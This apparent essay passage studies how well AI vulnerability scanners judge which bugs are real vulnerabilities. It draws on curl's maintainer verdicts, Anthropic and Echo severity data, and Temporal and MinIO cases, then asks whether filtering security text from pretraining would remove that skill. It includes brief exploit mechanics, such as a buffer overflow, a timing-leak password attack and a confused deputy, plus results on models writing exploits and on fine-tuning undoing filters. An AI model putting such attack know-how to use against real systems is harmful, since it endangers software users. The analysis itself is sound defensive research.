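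Knowledge is harder to compare, because an ordinary language model has read far more about attacks than any of these developers. We can infer little about what such a model would miss from a human reviewer's ignorance of MD5. None of the experiments tested a good programmer who knew nothing about security, so they can't show how well such a person would do. The students had heard of hashing, most reviewers knew about SQL injection, and even people without security training had picked up the idea that strangers attack websites.

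The answer seems to depend on the flaw. A programmer could find the negative vacation request by following the arithmetic, and the logged password by asking who reads the log. Recognising that MD5 is unsafe requires information from outside the program, though the programmer may be able to look it up. One reviewer in the 2022 experiment searched the web during the review to find out how strong MD5 was.

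## Can AI systems that find bugs tell which ones are vulnerabilities?

In 2026, AI systems reported thousands of supposed vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers. The maintainers' verdicts are a more realistic test of these systems than labelled functions are, because maintainers know what their software has to protect.

### Forty-five claims about curl

curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations. At the end of October one of its maintainers enrolled it in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses its AI models to search important open-source projects for security problems. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 security vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The scanner rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. It listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs.

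Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, and the other maintainers reached an initial verdict on all 45 claims:

| Maintainers' verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| "Just a bug" | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only five were vulnerabilities. In the case that was completely wrong, it flagged correct code as faulty and proposed a patch that would have introduced the reported vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that the scanner's reports were high quality but that it was "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

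About 43% of curl's vulnerability reports from earlier in the year were just bugs. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months before October, so this isn't a comparison between AI and people. One plausible reason for the difference is that a person decided to submit each of those reports and dropped some of the weaker claims first.

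The 11% looks worse than it is, for two reasons. The scanner rated nearly all its claims as low severity, so most of the disagreement was about whether a minor problem was a very minor vulnerability or not one at all. The maintainers also now reject more issues that seem too ridiculous or unlikely, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

curl is also one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. By May, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. When few real vulnerabilities are left, even a good judge will produce a fairly high share of false alarms.

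But this can't explain the whole result, because the scanner could also label findings as ordinary bugs. Even if all 23 findings it labelled that way really are ordinary (the maintainers hadn't yet analysed them), it wrongly labelled 40 of the 63 findings that weren't vulnerabilities as vulnerabilities. The 45 findings it labelled as vulnerabilities would then include all five real ones, but 45 picked at random from the 68 would also include all five about 12% of the time. So the scanner's labels are little evidence that it could tell curl's vulnerabilities from its other bugs.

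An earlier scan had a similar outcome on a smaller scale. Machine Herald's *curl's Daniel Stenberg Says Anthropic's Mythos Found One Low-Severity Bug* (2026) reports that in May, curl's security team received five claimed vulnerabilities from a scan with Claude Mythos Preview and accepted one, of low severity.

Stenberg writes that invented reports, once a serious nuisance, have practically disappeared since the spring, and that AI systems often give a good way to reproduce the problem. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he calls AI great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". In *ignore the slop*, he says this is no surprise, because human reporters are also bad at judging where a bug becomes a vulnerability and how severe it is.

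He also observes that AI systems tend to find problems that no user has ever run into, which often makes the reports less important. This argument is reasonable for ordinary bugs but weaker for vulnerabilities, because an attacker can deliberately supply the input that triggers the problem.

### Severity ratings that experts mostly accepted

Anthropic's own figures look far better. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them and were within one level of it in 98%.

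The agreement held up in a much larger sample. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find, and by 2 November it compared Claude's ratings with those of outside security firms for 1,868 findings. They agreed exactly in 88.0% of cases:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
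| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

The firms rated about two-thirds of these findings high, so a model that called everything high would have matched them 65% of the time. A common way to allow for this is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall proportions but assigned the ratings at random. That expected agreement is about 46%, so

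κ = (0.88 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.78

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is a good score, although the firms' ratings may have moved closer to Claude's if they saw Claude's first. The weak spot is the top rating, which the firms lowered in 44% of cases.

The way findings got into the table probably raised the score too. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from the same outside firms, confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. In the November table, the firms put 96% of Claude's high and critical findings in one of those two categories.

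The November table covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report to maintainers, with priority given to severe ones. A finding that a firm lowers from high to medium is therefore less likely to reach the table, so the table omits some of the disagreements. Something similar may have happened in April, when Anthropic sent its highest-severity findings to the contractors first. Another run of Mythos Preview had already checked whether each finding was "real and interesting".

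The table also has no category for a bug that isn't a vulnerability. Anthropic reports separately that the firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed (94.2%), but "confirmed" includes any real bug that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because it falls outside the project's threat model. By that standard, most of curl's 36 ordinary bugs could have counted as confirmed too, and the scanner's score on curl would have been as high as 91%, close to Anthropic's figure.

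### Eight critical ratings

Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security, analysed Anthropic's published results as of 22 May. By then, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and found 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Echo cautioned that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample and may have been the best candidates.

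Echo then took the 27 published findings that had CVE numbers and compared Mythos Preview's ratings with those of the maintainers and independent CVSS scorers:

| Severity | Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Only one of the eight critical ratings survived. The two sides disagreed on 14 of the 27 findings, and Mythos Preview's rating was too high in 13 of them. (It was too low for a flaw in jq, a tool for processing JSON data.)

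The sample of 27 findings is small and includes only flaws that were already published. But chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between Echo's result and Anthropic's. If each critical rating had a 56% chance of being upheld, as in the November table, at most one of eight would be upheld only about 1.5% of the time. A likelier explanation is that maintainers judge more strictly than the firms Anthropic has hired, because maintainers know more about how people use the software.

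#### Temporal

Temporal Server runs long sequences of tasks called workflows and keeps each user's workflows in a separate namespace. Some requests specified the namespace by both ID and name. The server checked the ID but acted on the name. An attacker could therefore combine the ID of their own namespace with the name of another user's, and the server would use its administrator rights to delete that user's workflows.

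Mythos Preview found a flaw in Temporal by reading the code and rated it critical in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), a report that includes no working attack. Temporal scored it 2.3 out of 10, which is low. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), the attacker needs an account with write permission in some namespace on the same cluster, and must know or guess the ID of a particular workflow. The server must also be configured to give its internal components access to every namespace.

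The model had identified the administrator rights, but it couldn't determine from the code how many customers use that configuration or how easily an outsider could learn a workflow's ID. The low score is also open to dispute, because the flaw affected Temporal's own cloud service too when the attacker and the victim shared the same part of it.

#### MinIO

MinIO stores files across several machines, which prove their identity to one another with a token made from the cluster's root password. One internal operation for reading files did not reject `..` in a path, so a caller could read files outside the storage folders. Related operations rejected such paths, so the omission was visible in the code.

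Mythos Preview rated the flaw critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium. An attacker must already have the root credential, can only read files, and can't attack a single-machine installation. NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail* lists a score of 6.9 from GitHub, which assigned the CVE number. NVD hasn't given the flaw its own score.

According to the advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026) reproduces, the harm depends on how MinIO is installed. If MinIO runs under its own user account, the attacker can read that account's files, including encryption keys. If it runs in a container as root, which was long the default, the attacker can read any file on the host machine. Anthropic withdrew its report on 19 August, according to its entry *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), but the advisory has not been withdrawn.

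#### Counting the preconditions

A week after publishing both findings, Anthropic recommended a procedure that would have lowered both ratings. *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) advises having a model write down what an attacker needs before it chooses a severity. Otherwise the model may fixate on the type of bug ("SQL injection, so critical") and inflate the rating. As a starting point, the paper suggests rating a bug high or critical if it can be attacked over the network with no login and no preconditions, medium if there are one or two preconditions, and low if there are three or more.

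By a rough count, Temporal's flaw has three preconditions (the account, the workflow ID and the configuration) and MinIO's has two (the root credential and a cluster of several machines). The procedure therefore gives Temporal's flaw a low rating and MinIO's a medium one, the same ratings the maintainers gave. Cases like these may have inspired the advice, so this isn't an independent test. Still, the match suggests that the model erred partly in how it weighed conditions, since it could have found some of them in the code.

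More capable models don't necessarily avoid this problem. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) compares eight models' severity judgements with the CVSS ratings that software makers and researchers had agreed on for 240 bug-bounty reports (flaws reported for a reward). The models' errors followed patterns. In one example, a frontier model with access to tools inferred that an attacker could take over an account, which the report had never claimed.

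### Why the figures don't contradict one another

The various percentages answer different questions:

| Result | Who judged | Which findings | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.2% confirmed (Anthropic) | Hired security firms | Those sent to the firms for review | Is the bug real? |
| 88.0% exact agreement (Anthropic) | Hired security firms | Those reported or due to be reported | How severe is it? |
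| 13 of 27 ratings matched (Echo) | Maintainers and independent scorers | Published findings with CVE numbers | How severe is it? |
| 5 of 45 confirmed (curl) | The project's maintainers | Everything the scanner called a vulnerability | Does our policy count it? |

AI systems did well at finding real bugs in every row of the table that tested this. For example, curl's maintainers found a real problem in 41 of 45 reports. The systems' severity ratings look good when outside experts judge them, but rather poor when the people responsible for the software do. The weakest result is for curl, where the question was whether a minor bug met the project's own threshold for a vulnerability.

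One would expect roughly this order if the models understand programs well but lack information about particular projects. Anthropic says maintainers often apply severity rules that Claude doesn't have access to when it assesses a bug. Echo's chief technology officer, Eylam Milner, says the remaining problem is judgment, which "doesn't scale the way model inference does", according to Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster*. Echo sells help with this problem, so it benefits from making it look large, but maintainers with nothing to sell make similar complaints.

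### What maintainers have to do with the reports

The Linux kernel's maintainers have had more trouble than curl's with reports of bugs that don't exist. According to a French summary by Samuel (2026), in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, Greg Kroah-Hartman said in a talk in August that between a quarter and a third of the bugs that even the best models report are false positives. Recognising them requires knowing the code very well. The maintainers now ask reporters to send a fix with each report, which filters out some of the false positives.

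That rate is well above the rate for curl, where 9% of 45 claims weren't bugs. But it is an experienced maintainer's estimate, not a published count. Anyone using any model can also send reports to the kernel developers, whereas the curl claims came from one company's system. The kernel is also much larger, and whether a piece of its code is faulty may depend on a guarantee that a distant part of the system provides.

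A maintainer can reject a false bug report by showing that the code is correct. When a real bug is mislabeled as a vulnerability, the maintainer has to accept that the code is wrong and then work out what an attacker could gain, which is why Stenberg's slides describe better reports as taking more time. Each of these takes curl's team hours to days to assess, though the fix is usually quick.

The slides also quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them supposedly high-severity. If security engineers spent half an hour on each finding, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, not including the cost of fixes.

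Several people often run the same tools on the same code, so maintainers also receive duplicate reports. Kroah-Hartman suspected that AI companies pass one user's findings on to others. A reader of the summary offered a simpler explanation, that everyone is sending similar requests to the same four or five models.

### Does it help to give the model the policy?

If missing information causes most of the wrong labels, supplying it should correct them. Anthropic's guide says the most common cause of false positives is a poor understanding of a project's trust boundaries. One team it describes had a 40% false positive rate because the developers rejected findings that didn't fit the project's threat model, even though the reported attacks worked. The head of security at another company said the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us".

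The most direct comparison comes from ZeroPath, a company that sells an AI code scanner. In *How to Reduce False Positives by 76% with Repo Context* (2026), ZeroPath describes scanning two programs, a build tool that people run on their own machines and a web service. The company scanned the same version of each twice, first without and then with a few facts about who runs the program, which inputs are trusted and how users log in.

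| | Without the facts | With the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Build tool: all issues | 2,216 | 530 |
| Build tool: confirmed issues | 62 | 32 |
| Build tool: confirmed and high severity | 17 | 17 |
| Web service: all issues | 286 | 84 |
| Web service: confirmed issues | 33 | 9 |

Most of the items that disappeared from the build tool's list concerned its ability to run commands, which would be a disaster in a public web service but is the purpose of a build tool. This is the same difference as between settings A and B, and a few sentences were enough to convey it.

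The result is encouraging, but it comes from ZeroPath, which sells the scanner and also decided which issues were real. The company says it lost no high-severity bugs, but it counts those bugs separately only for the build tool. Nobody outside the company checked whether the 24 confirmed issues that vanished from the web service's results were harmless.

*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which AI agents searched Rust code that gives programs access to libraries written in other languages. The researchers gave some agents triage rules defining an acceptable finding, which are related to a threat model but not the same thing. They then counted how many findings met the rules, meaning a maintainer could accept them as filed. The share was between 17% and 51% for agents without the rules and between 74% and 81% for agents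 with them.

The added instructions did not help the agents find more bugs. With no special instructions, one model filed 87 findings, of which 27 met the triage rules. Given only those rules, it filed 65, of which 51 met them, but it found fewer previously unknown defects (18 instead of 32 over three audits). An agent told only to provide evidence stopped searching earlier. Some improvement was to be expected, because the findings were judged by the same rules used as instructions. Still, the agents could evidently apply a standard once they had it, though they rarely did so unprompted.

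The Apache Software Foundation tried something similar on a larger scale in August, when it scanned 230 of its code repositories with Claude Mythos 5. Beforehand, 75 project committees helped prepare threat models that described what each project trusted and what it excluded. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, because the model didn't spend time rediscovering deliberate design decisions. The threat models also let maintainers leave out findings that fell outside them. The foundation describes the false-positive rate as low but doesn't compare the rates with and without threat models.

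#### curl's sixteen exclusions

The curl repository has a policy that lists sixteen kinds of problem that don't count as security issues and gives a reason for each. For example, the policy excludes malicious curl commands because an attacker who can persuade somebody to run one could just as well persuade them to run a command that deletes all their files. In *not a security issue* (2026), a developer describes an informal trial on curl in which AI scanners read this policy and applied it without being asked.

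One scanner found that curl could exhaust its call stack while processing the parts of a web form. It built a 150,000-line settings file to prove this, and AddressSanitizer confirmed the error. The scanner then filed the problem as an ordinary bug because an attack would require a user to run curl with the attacker's settings. The developer thought these results contained less noise than scans of projects without a written policy, but didn't measure the difference or repeat the scan without the policy.

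*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reviews the labels that AI agents give their findings using a general rule that a crash is a vulnerability if an attacker's input can cause it, and otherwise just a bug. This sensible rule would sometimes give the wrong answer for curl, even if the agent understood the code perfectly, because curl's policy excludes some crashes that a malicious server can cause.

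The policy was already public when OSS Scanner sent its 45 claims in November. It is unclear whether the scanner used it. If it did, the policy wasn't enough to tell which bugs the maintainers would count as vulnerabilities, perhaps because they had changed their threshold since writing it.

A threat model can also hide real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's guide warns that a model will report too little if it wrongly treats an internet-facing service as internal. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* describes a scanner that drafts the threat model from the code and lets users edit it, so an early mistake could affect every later scan until someone corrects it. A fall in the number of reports doesn't show whether the scanner has dropped harmless bugs or dangerous ones.

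A better test would run one model on the same code with and without the project's policy, and have maintainers judge both sets of findings without knowing which was which. They would also have to judge the findings that the policy removed. curl's maintainers have published their verdicts on all 45 claims, so researchers already have a small set of real bugs to start with.

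## How much of this judgement could filtering training data remove?

Adding a few facts about a project to a model's prompt can change which bugs it reports as vulnerabilities. Filtering training data instead keeps the model from learning some of what it would need to make that judgement. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers filtered out security text and then tested whether the model could still find bugs or tell which were vulnerabilities. The best evidence on filtering comes from biology and medicine.

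### Filters in biology and medicine

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to produce language models that knew little about subjects related to biological weapons. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on those subjects, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version ran the flagged documents from a shorter final stage through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

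They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of two tests of dangerous biology, and worse than an unfiltered model on the other. The researchers saw no harm to unrelated knowledge. They also fine-tuned the models, as an adversary might, on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

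But the filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it was given to them. They answered well when each question came with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and tried to remove it while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training procedure either ignored them when it updated the model or replaced them with a placeholder. With placeholders, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Filtered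 models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and both kinds of filter worked better on larger models.

The results for protein models are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the models' training data. The filtered models became worse at tasks on viral proteins but performed about as well on others, and the effect was again greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computer time even with the largest model (3 billion parameters). The researchers also estimate that a fine-tuning run like those of O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50 for someone who already had suitable text.

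General knowledge also made up for part of what the filter removed. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained on filtered data still improved 36% as much as those trained on unfiltered data at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, though the uncertainty is large (13% to 60%). They presumably learned to do this from other proteins.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training documents, but fails for tendencies such as toxic language, which don't require such knowledge. This distinction is useful for sorting the four judgements, although nobody has tested it on software.

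### Where a model could learn each judgement

| Judgement | Where a model could learn it | Could a filter pick that text out? | What a model could work out without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the behaviour wrong? | Language manuals, code, tests, ordinary bug reports | Not without removing much of the material on programming | Almost everything, if it knows what the program should do |
| Can an attacker trigger it? | Documentation of networks, file formats and permissions; general knowledge of who uses a program | Mostly not | Usually who supplies an input |
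| What does the attacker gain? | Manuals for processors and operating systems; exploit write-ups and hacking courses | The write-ups and courses, but not the manuals | Simple gains, such as seeing a private picture; complicated attacks with more difficulty |
| Did the security policy forbid that gain? | Project policies; general knowledge of what people expect | The policies, though a user can paste them into the prompt | Obvious rules, but not a project's exceptions |

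Filtering is unlikely to remove the first judgement, because a model can learn from any explanation of arrays that 40 bytes don't fit into 16. The exceptions are cases that depend on a specific fact, such as the weakness of MD5. Even then, programmers repeat that fact in so many ordinary places that a filter would have to be very thorough to remove it, and one sentence in a prompt would restore it.

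Whether an attacker can reach a bug depends mostly on where the data comes from. A model that learns how web servers work also learns that requests come from strangers, even if its training data never described an attack. It may still misjudge less familiar boundaries, such as a USB device that sends deliberately false data.

Attacker gain is the most mixed of the four. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel and asked it to pick out the ones that might be exploitable. It chose 40, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. One of the flaws let an attacker change single bits at a certain distance past a block of memory. The model worked out that one of those bits could be the bit that permits writing in a page table, the record of which memory a program may use and how. Somebody could learn each of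 those facts from a processor manual and the kernel's source code.

For another exploit, the model needed the kernel to reuse a freed piece of memory for a different purpose, and it used what the researchers call a standard kernel exploitation technique. Exploit write-ups explain such techniques, often by name, so a filter could find many of these write-ups. The model probably didn't have to reinvent this technique, though it might have done so.

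Security literature often can't settle whether a bug counts as a vulnerability when the answer depends on a project's policy. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described logic vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, including one in which the kernel deliberately reveals one of its own addresses to ordinary programs. But the threat model that the kernel's developers published in May classifies leaked addresses as ordinary bugs. A model trained on every published exploit could still have failed to predict that classification.

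### Finding a counterexample

Understanding programs may be enough if somebody supplies the rest. Once a prompt states what a program must never do and which inputs other people can choose, finding a vulnerability is a search for a counterexample, much like disproving a claim in mathematics. Let A be the set of inputs that other people can choose, P(a) everything that happens when the program receives input a, and R the requirement. The task is to find

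an a in A for which P(a) breaks R.

The prompt supplies A and R, and the model has to understand P. A request about the 16-byte routine, with its buffer at addresses 1000 to 1015, needs no security terms:

> Other people choose the length, from 0 to 255, and all the bytes that follow. The routine must not change any address outside 1000 to 1015 when it copies those bytes. Find a length and bytes that make it change one.

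The routine writes its last byte at address 1000 + length − 1. That address is allowed only if

1000 + length − 1 ≤ 1015, which means length ≤ 16.

Other people may choose any length up to 255, so the smallest counterexample is a length of 17. A second requirement could be that the number at addresses 1016 to 1019 stays at 0 during the copy. A length of 17 with a final byte of 1 breaks that too. In the layout used earlier, this number records whether the user is an administrator, so the model has produced a way for a stranger to become one, even though nothing in the request was about administrators.

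The same method works for the function that shows pictures to the wrong people:

> Anyone may call `show_picture` under their own name, with any picture number. It must return a picture only to its owner and the owner's friends. Find a call that breaks this rule.

The function never uses the caller's name, so any caller who is neither the owner nor a friend is a counterexample, such as Carl asking for Ana's picture 7. If the programmers add the two missing lines, Carl and every other such caller get an error. They can confirm the repair by running the same search again and finding no counterexample.

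Sometimes the prompt can leave R unstated. Carlini and colleagues describe logic bugs as gaps between what code does and what its specification or security model requires. They report that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish intended from actual behaviour. For example, it identifies that a login function is meant to admit only authorised users, even when the code also admits others.

General improvements in a model also appear to make it better at finding bugs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. In one test, the model received about 830 entry points into open-source programs, without any hints about where the flaws were. It caused at least a memory-safety crash on 79.4% of the targets, compared with 38.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 80% for the stronger Mythos 5.

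That is an impressive result for a model without special training, but the test fixes two of the judgements in advance. The entry point determines which input the model may choose, and the requirement is always that no memory error occurs, which leaves the model to search for an input that causes one.

### What the search can miss

People with security experience would object that the hard part is often choosing R, or deciding what belongs in P(a). Timing leaks are a good example. This hypothetical function compares a guess with a secret word of four lowercase letters:

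```
def same(guess, secret):
    for i in range(4):
        if guess[i] != secret[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

Suppose a program that checks a four-letter password returns the right answer for every guess, but stops at the first wrong letter. It then takes slightly longer when the first letter is right. Someone who can measure the difference can find the first letter in at most 26 tries, then the second, and so on. This takes at most 4 × 26 = 104 tries, whereas blind guessing could take 26⁴ = 456,976.

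Python's rules define what the function returns but not how long it takes. A model that checks only the return values will find no counterexample. Noninterference covers this leak only if somebody thinks to include running time among the things an observer can see. People who have read about timing attacks include it almost automatically.

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Suppose a backup program runs with administrator rights and copies any file a user names into any folder the user chooses. An employee who isn't allowed to read the payroll file asks for a copy in their own folder. The operating system lets the backup program read the file because it has administrator rights, and the backup program makes the copy. Both have followed their specifications, but the employee can now see everyone's salary. Temporal's flaw had this form,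 since the server used its own administrator rights to delete another user's workflows.

Better requirements would catch both problems, as a defender of the first view can point out. One could require that response times not depend on the secret, and that nobody obtain a copy of a file they may not read. But knowing which requirements to write is a large part of a security specialist's expertise. Much of their experience is knowing what other people forgot to require and where such omissions usually occur.

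A model without that list might still find vulnerabilities by searching longer. Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 in total and found several dozen problems. The run that found the TCP flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. If security knowledge mainly helps a model choose where to look, filtering it out would make each discovery more expensive without preventing it. This is a guess, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

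Building exploits may depend more on special training than finding bugs does. In the test where Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at causing crashes, it gained full control over what the program executed on 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In another test, Anthropic gave the models crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents this gap as the deliberate result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

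But the two models may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of training. Opus 5 also did far better than Opus 4.8, which succeeded in only 22 of the 250 attempts, so general ability evidently helps with exploits too.

More security text in the training data would not always help a model judge which flaws matter. Hacking courses don't cover where a project such as curl draws the line between bugs and vulnerabilities.

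### Security lessons in ordinary documents

A third view is that nobody can cleanly separate security knowledge from programming knowledge, because programmers write about both in the same places. Manuals state which lengths a function accepts. Protocol standards describe what a computer should do with an invalid message, and code comments name the party that a routine doesn't trust. Consider two invented messages for the same change to the 16-byte routine:

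- "Fix buffer overflow that lets a remote attacker run code"
- "Reject input longer than 16 bytes"

If a filter removed text containing security terms, the model would probably miss only the remark about what a stranger could do without the added check. It would still see the check and the reason for it.

A more sophisticated filter could examine the code instead of the words, but it would then have to recognise silent fixes, which models given only code do poorly when they must keep false alarms very low. Someone filtering a corpus can accept many more false alarms, as O'Brien and colleagues did. In programming, however, words such as "overflow", "injection" and "privilege" are common in ordinary technical writing, so dropping every document with two of them would remove a lot that a coding model needs.

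A model can also learn from small amounts of leftover text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional short passages in its English training documents. They filter individual tokens because unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Their method could cut a warning about attackers out of the middle of a manual and keep the rest. But it would presumably keep a sentence like "the caller must check that the length is at most 16", which supplies the requirement R for the search.

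According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), models learn common vulnerabilities as well as useful habits from public code. Some developers therefore already try to remove insecure code from the training data so that models write safer programs. A filter meant to hinder attackers would instead remove explanations of the mistakes. The two aims could conflict, because a model that has seen plenty of flawed code but few explanations of the flaws might well repeat them.

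The third view is convincing about wrong behaviour and most of attacker reach. It goes too far on attacker gain, because a detailed exploit write-up is fairly easy to tell from a language manual. Medicine and biology also overlap a great deal, yet token filtering removed much of a model's medical ability with only a modest loss in biology.

### An experiment with security papers

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, come closest to a direct test. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. To this they could add about 40 million tokens on each of four special subjects, one of which was cybersecurity. A filtered model could thus lack the security papers and still have nearly all the code. (The exception was code in the language Lisp, which served as another of the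 special subjects.)

Their cybersecurity category shows how hard it is to separate security knowledge from general programming knowledge. It contained papers on security and cryptography, but also on networks and operating systems, much of which is ordinary knowledge for a systems programmer.

The researchers scored each model by how well it predicted text compared with a model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the two did equally well, while 0.6 means the model did only as well as the unfiltered one had after 60% of its training. Filtered models scored 0.99 on general text. The researchers then repeated the experiment with subject labels on only half of the training data, so the filter missed documents in the other half on the subjects it was supposed to remove. The average score on those subjects was 0.85, which means the models had learned most of the material anyway. An alternative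 method, which steers each subject into a part of the network that developers can later switch off, lowered the score to 0.60.

The unlabelled half resembles the security lessons scattered through manuals and commit messages, which no filter is likely to label completely. But the experiment can't show how filtering would affect bug finding. A model might be poor at predicting the next word of a cryptography paper and still notice that a 17th byte doesn't fit. The training data also still included the web text and code, along with any security material in them. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method."

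A direct test would be expensive. In the experiments described earlier, models with around 7 to 15 billion parameters could hardly tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones, so filtering would have little ability to remove at that size. Researchers would probably have to train two much larger models from scratch, one with security text and one without, and test both on the same bugs.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give cyber misuse as one reason for developing a stronger method than filtering alone. They interrupt ordinary training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at the unwanted subject. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained only with filtering to catch up with an unfiltered model. They tested the method on medicine rather than security, so the result leaves the question open.

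ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cybersecurity capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the model as more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cybersecurity, which is roughly what we would expect if those efforts partly succeeded. But Anthropic may not have filtered the training data, since developers can reduce a skill in many other ways.

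Filtering may also be easier to undo for security than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of good text will hinder anyone who tries to fine-tune the missing knowledge back into a model, and mention that the datasets and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make. For security, enormous numbers of vulnerability descriptions, patches and exploit write-ups are free online. The risk of fine-tuning applies mostly to models that people can download and modify. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and doesn't offer fine-tuning, users can't retrain it, but they can still put the missing text in a prompt.

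### Skills that nobody explicitly trained

The best-known statement of the view that security skill follows from general ability comes from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and describe the skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy."

This is good evidence that a developer can end up with a model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities without setting out to build one. It doesn't show that the training data contained no security text, because the statement is about the developers' aims. A large collection of web text normally includes security material unless somebody removes it, so the pretraining data can contain thousands of exploit write-ups even if nobody explicitly trains the model to write exploits.

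The statement also doesn't show that Mythos Preview could have done without such text. General improvements may have allowed it to make better use of what it had read. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had presumably read much of the same literature, yet it produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The comparison suggests that reading about exploits isn't enough to produce them, but it doesn't show whether a model could produce them without that reading.

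Carlini and colleagues also point out that a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. The model could still have used a pattern learned from similar flaws, because a model trained on many examples of missing length checks is well placed to recognise another.

### What defenders could lose

A security filter might impair a model's ability to sort and name bugs more than its ability to find them. No experiment has tested this, so it is an inference from how filters work and what each task requires.

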